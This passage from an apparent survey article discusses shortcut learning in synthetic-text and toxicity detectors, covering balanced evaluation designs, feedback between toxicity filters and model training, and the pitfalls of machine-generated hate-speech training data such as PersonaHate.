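A detector that labeled every toxic text "human" and every other text "machine" would be right about the 400 toxic human texts and the 980 harmless machine texts, or 69% of the collection, without having learned anything about how machines write. It would mislabel all 600 harmless human texts as machine-written and all the machine-written hate speech as human.

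A real detector would combine this shortcut with other evidence, but the shortcut could still decide the result. In this collection, a toxic text is 20 times as likely to come from a person as from a machine (400 to 20). Suppose the phrasing of a hateful post, taken alone, favours a machine by 10 to 1. If the two clues are independent, the combined odds are 2 to 1 in favour of a person, and the detector gives the post a score of 0.33. A harmless post with the same phrasing has combined odds of about 16 to 1 in favour of a machine and scores 0.94, so the detector would miss a bot's hateful post even though it would catch a harmless one from the same bot.

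An ordinary test would hardly reveal the problem, because a detector that missed all 20 toxic machine texts but made no other errors would still be 99% accurate.

Researchers could expose the rule with a balanced test, using 500 texts from each of the four groups and reporting accuracy separately for each. The rule would get 100% on toxic human texts and harmless machine texts, but 0% on harmless human texts and toxic machine texts. Its overall accuracy would fall from 69% to 50%, the same as guessing.

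The texts in the four groups should also be similar in topic, length and platform. Otherwise a detector could do well by relying on length, for example, if most of the toxic machine texts were short. The machine texts should come from several generators and must include some from open models, because some commercial models refuse to write hate. With 500 texts in a group, the margin of error is at most about 4 percentage points.

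Researchers could use the same 2,000 texts to test a toxicity detector. If it caught 90% of the human-written hate speech but only 70% of the machine-written hate speech, or flagged harmless machine texts more often than harmless human ones, its decisions would depend on whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

Researchers could also remove insults from a text without changing who wrote it. Replacing "an idiot" with "an optimist" in "Only an idiot would vote for this council again" removes the insult but provides almost no evidence about who wrote the comment. If many such edits inside longer texts consistently raised a synthetic-text detector's scores, the detector would be using politeness as a sign of machine authorship.

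### Toxicity detectors in the making of language models

Toxicity detectors may have helped make machine text polite, because AI developers use them to filter training data and evaluate finished models. OpenAI, for example, used its moderation service to test GPT-4 before release, according to Shen and colleagues.

If the same detector filters the training data and scores the model's output, its mistakes can reinforce each other. Suppose it wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts in a certain dialect and 1% of other harmless posts. Filtering then leaves less of the dialect in the training data. If the model writes in the dialect anyway, the detector is also more likely to count that text as toxic, which gives the developer a reason to train the model out of it. Avoiding the dialect improves the model's safety score without making the model any less abusive.

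Researchers have also used Perspective's scores as training labels for other classifiers and for methods that steer a language model away from toxic text, and then used Perspective to judge the results. Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective's threshold became the field's working definition of toxicity. They acknowledge that they relied on qualitative evidence and a survey of papers, and did not measure how strongly the errors reinforce each other.

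Filtering and grading with toxicity detectors plausibly also make machine text more polite than human text, but this is an inference that neither Hartmann and colleagues nor Pagan and colleagues tested. Filters remove rude examples, and grading favours models that rarely write anything a detector would flag. If a synthetic-text detector then learned to treat rudeness as a sign of human authorship, it would be relying partly on the effects of earlier toxicity detectors.

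Some evidence suggests that filtering isn't the main cause. Pagan and colleagues found that base models were usually harder to detect than versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. Filtering the original training data affects both versions, so the difference must come from the later training, where developers reward helpful and courteous answers. Nudo and colleagues also obtained toxic replies, which shows that the models could still be rude. Researchers could test the effect of filtering directly by training two models on the same collection, filtering it for only one of them, and comparing how often each writes toxic text.

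### Synthetic hate as training data

Developers also use language models to write training examples for toxicity detectors, because random samples contain few hateful posts. ToxiGen, which *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off* (2026) cites, is a large machine-generated dataset made for this purpose. It includes implicit hate, which has no open insults.

In *PersonaHate*, eight language models wrote 791,283 usable texts about 34 identity groups, using only about $120 in fees and 40 hours of GPU time. Six automatic judges, four language models and two moderation tools, then voted on each text. A text was labeled hateful if at least four judges agreed that it was, and 13.9% of the texts met that threshold. In a check of 400 texts, the majority vote of three human annotators matched the automatic label 87% of the time.

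Synthetic examples can teach a toxicity detector to treat machine style as a sign of hate, the reverse of the politeness shortcut. Suppose a developer has 5,000 harmless and 1,000 hateful comments by people, and balances the classes by adding 4,000 hateful comments written by a language model. A classifier that flags every machine-written text and passes every human one would be right about 9,000 of the 10,000 comments. In use, it would flag a chatbot's polite notice about a meeting and miss every hateful comment by a person.

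The developer can remove this clue by adding harmless machine texts as well. The human comments include five harmless ones for each hateful one. Matching that ratio among the machine texts would require 20,000 harmless ones, and machine authorship would then no longer indicate whether a comment was hateful.

The *PersonaHate* dataset avoids the problem in another way, because language models wrote all its hateful and harmless texts. But a generator's style can still be a clue to whether a text is hateful. Only about 4% of the texts by GPT-4o-mini, Claude and Gemini were hateful, compared with 15% to 19% of those by the five open models. By these figures, the three commercial models wrote about 23% of the harmless texts and only 5% of the hateful ones. The final training set has equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts about each group. If it otherwise kept these proportions, only about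 one in five of its texts by the commercial models would be hateful, and a detector could learn to treat their style as a sign that a text is harmless. To prevent this, the developer would have to balance hateful and harmless texts for each generator as well as for each group.

The detectors trained on this dataset learned more than style. Fine-tuning on it raised the average F1 of Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, from 70.7% to 78.4% on four benchmarks, three of which consist of human text. The fine-tuned model also outperformed Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier built on the same model, on three of the four benchmarks, at least two of which consist of human text.

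Synthetic examples also tend to be repetitive. *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (2025) examines models that rewrite toxic text politely, a task related to detection. Models trained on synthetic toxic text did worse than models trained on human text, mainly because the synthetic text had a much narrower range of insults. One generator used the same swear word over 15,000 times, more than twice as often as the most common toxic term appeared in the human data. A detector trained on such text could learn to recognize that swear word well but learn little about rarer insults.

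More synthetic data may not solve this. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) compares human and synthetic examples for text classification in general. Classifiers trained on human examples kept improving as the number of examples grew, while those trained on synthetic ones levelled off. With 400 examples, the gap was up to 5% in languages with plenty of available text and up to 10% in others. However, the researchers did not ask the generator for variety. The *PersonaHate* pipeline tries to provide that variety by having the models write as 2,285 different characters.
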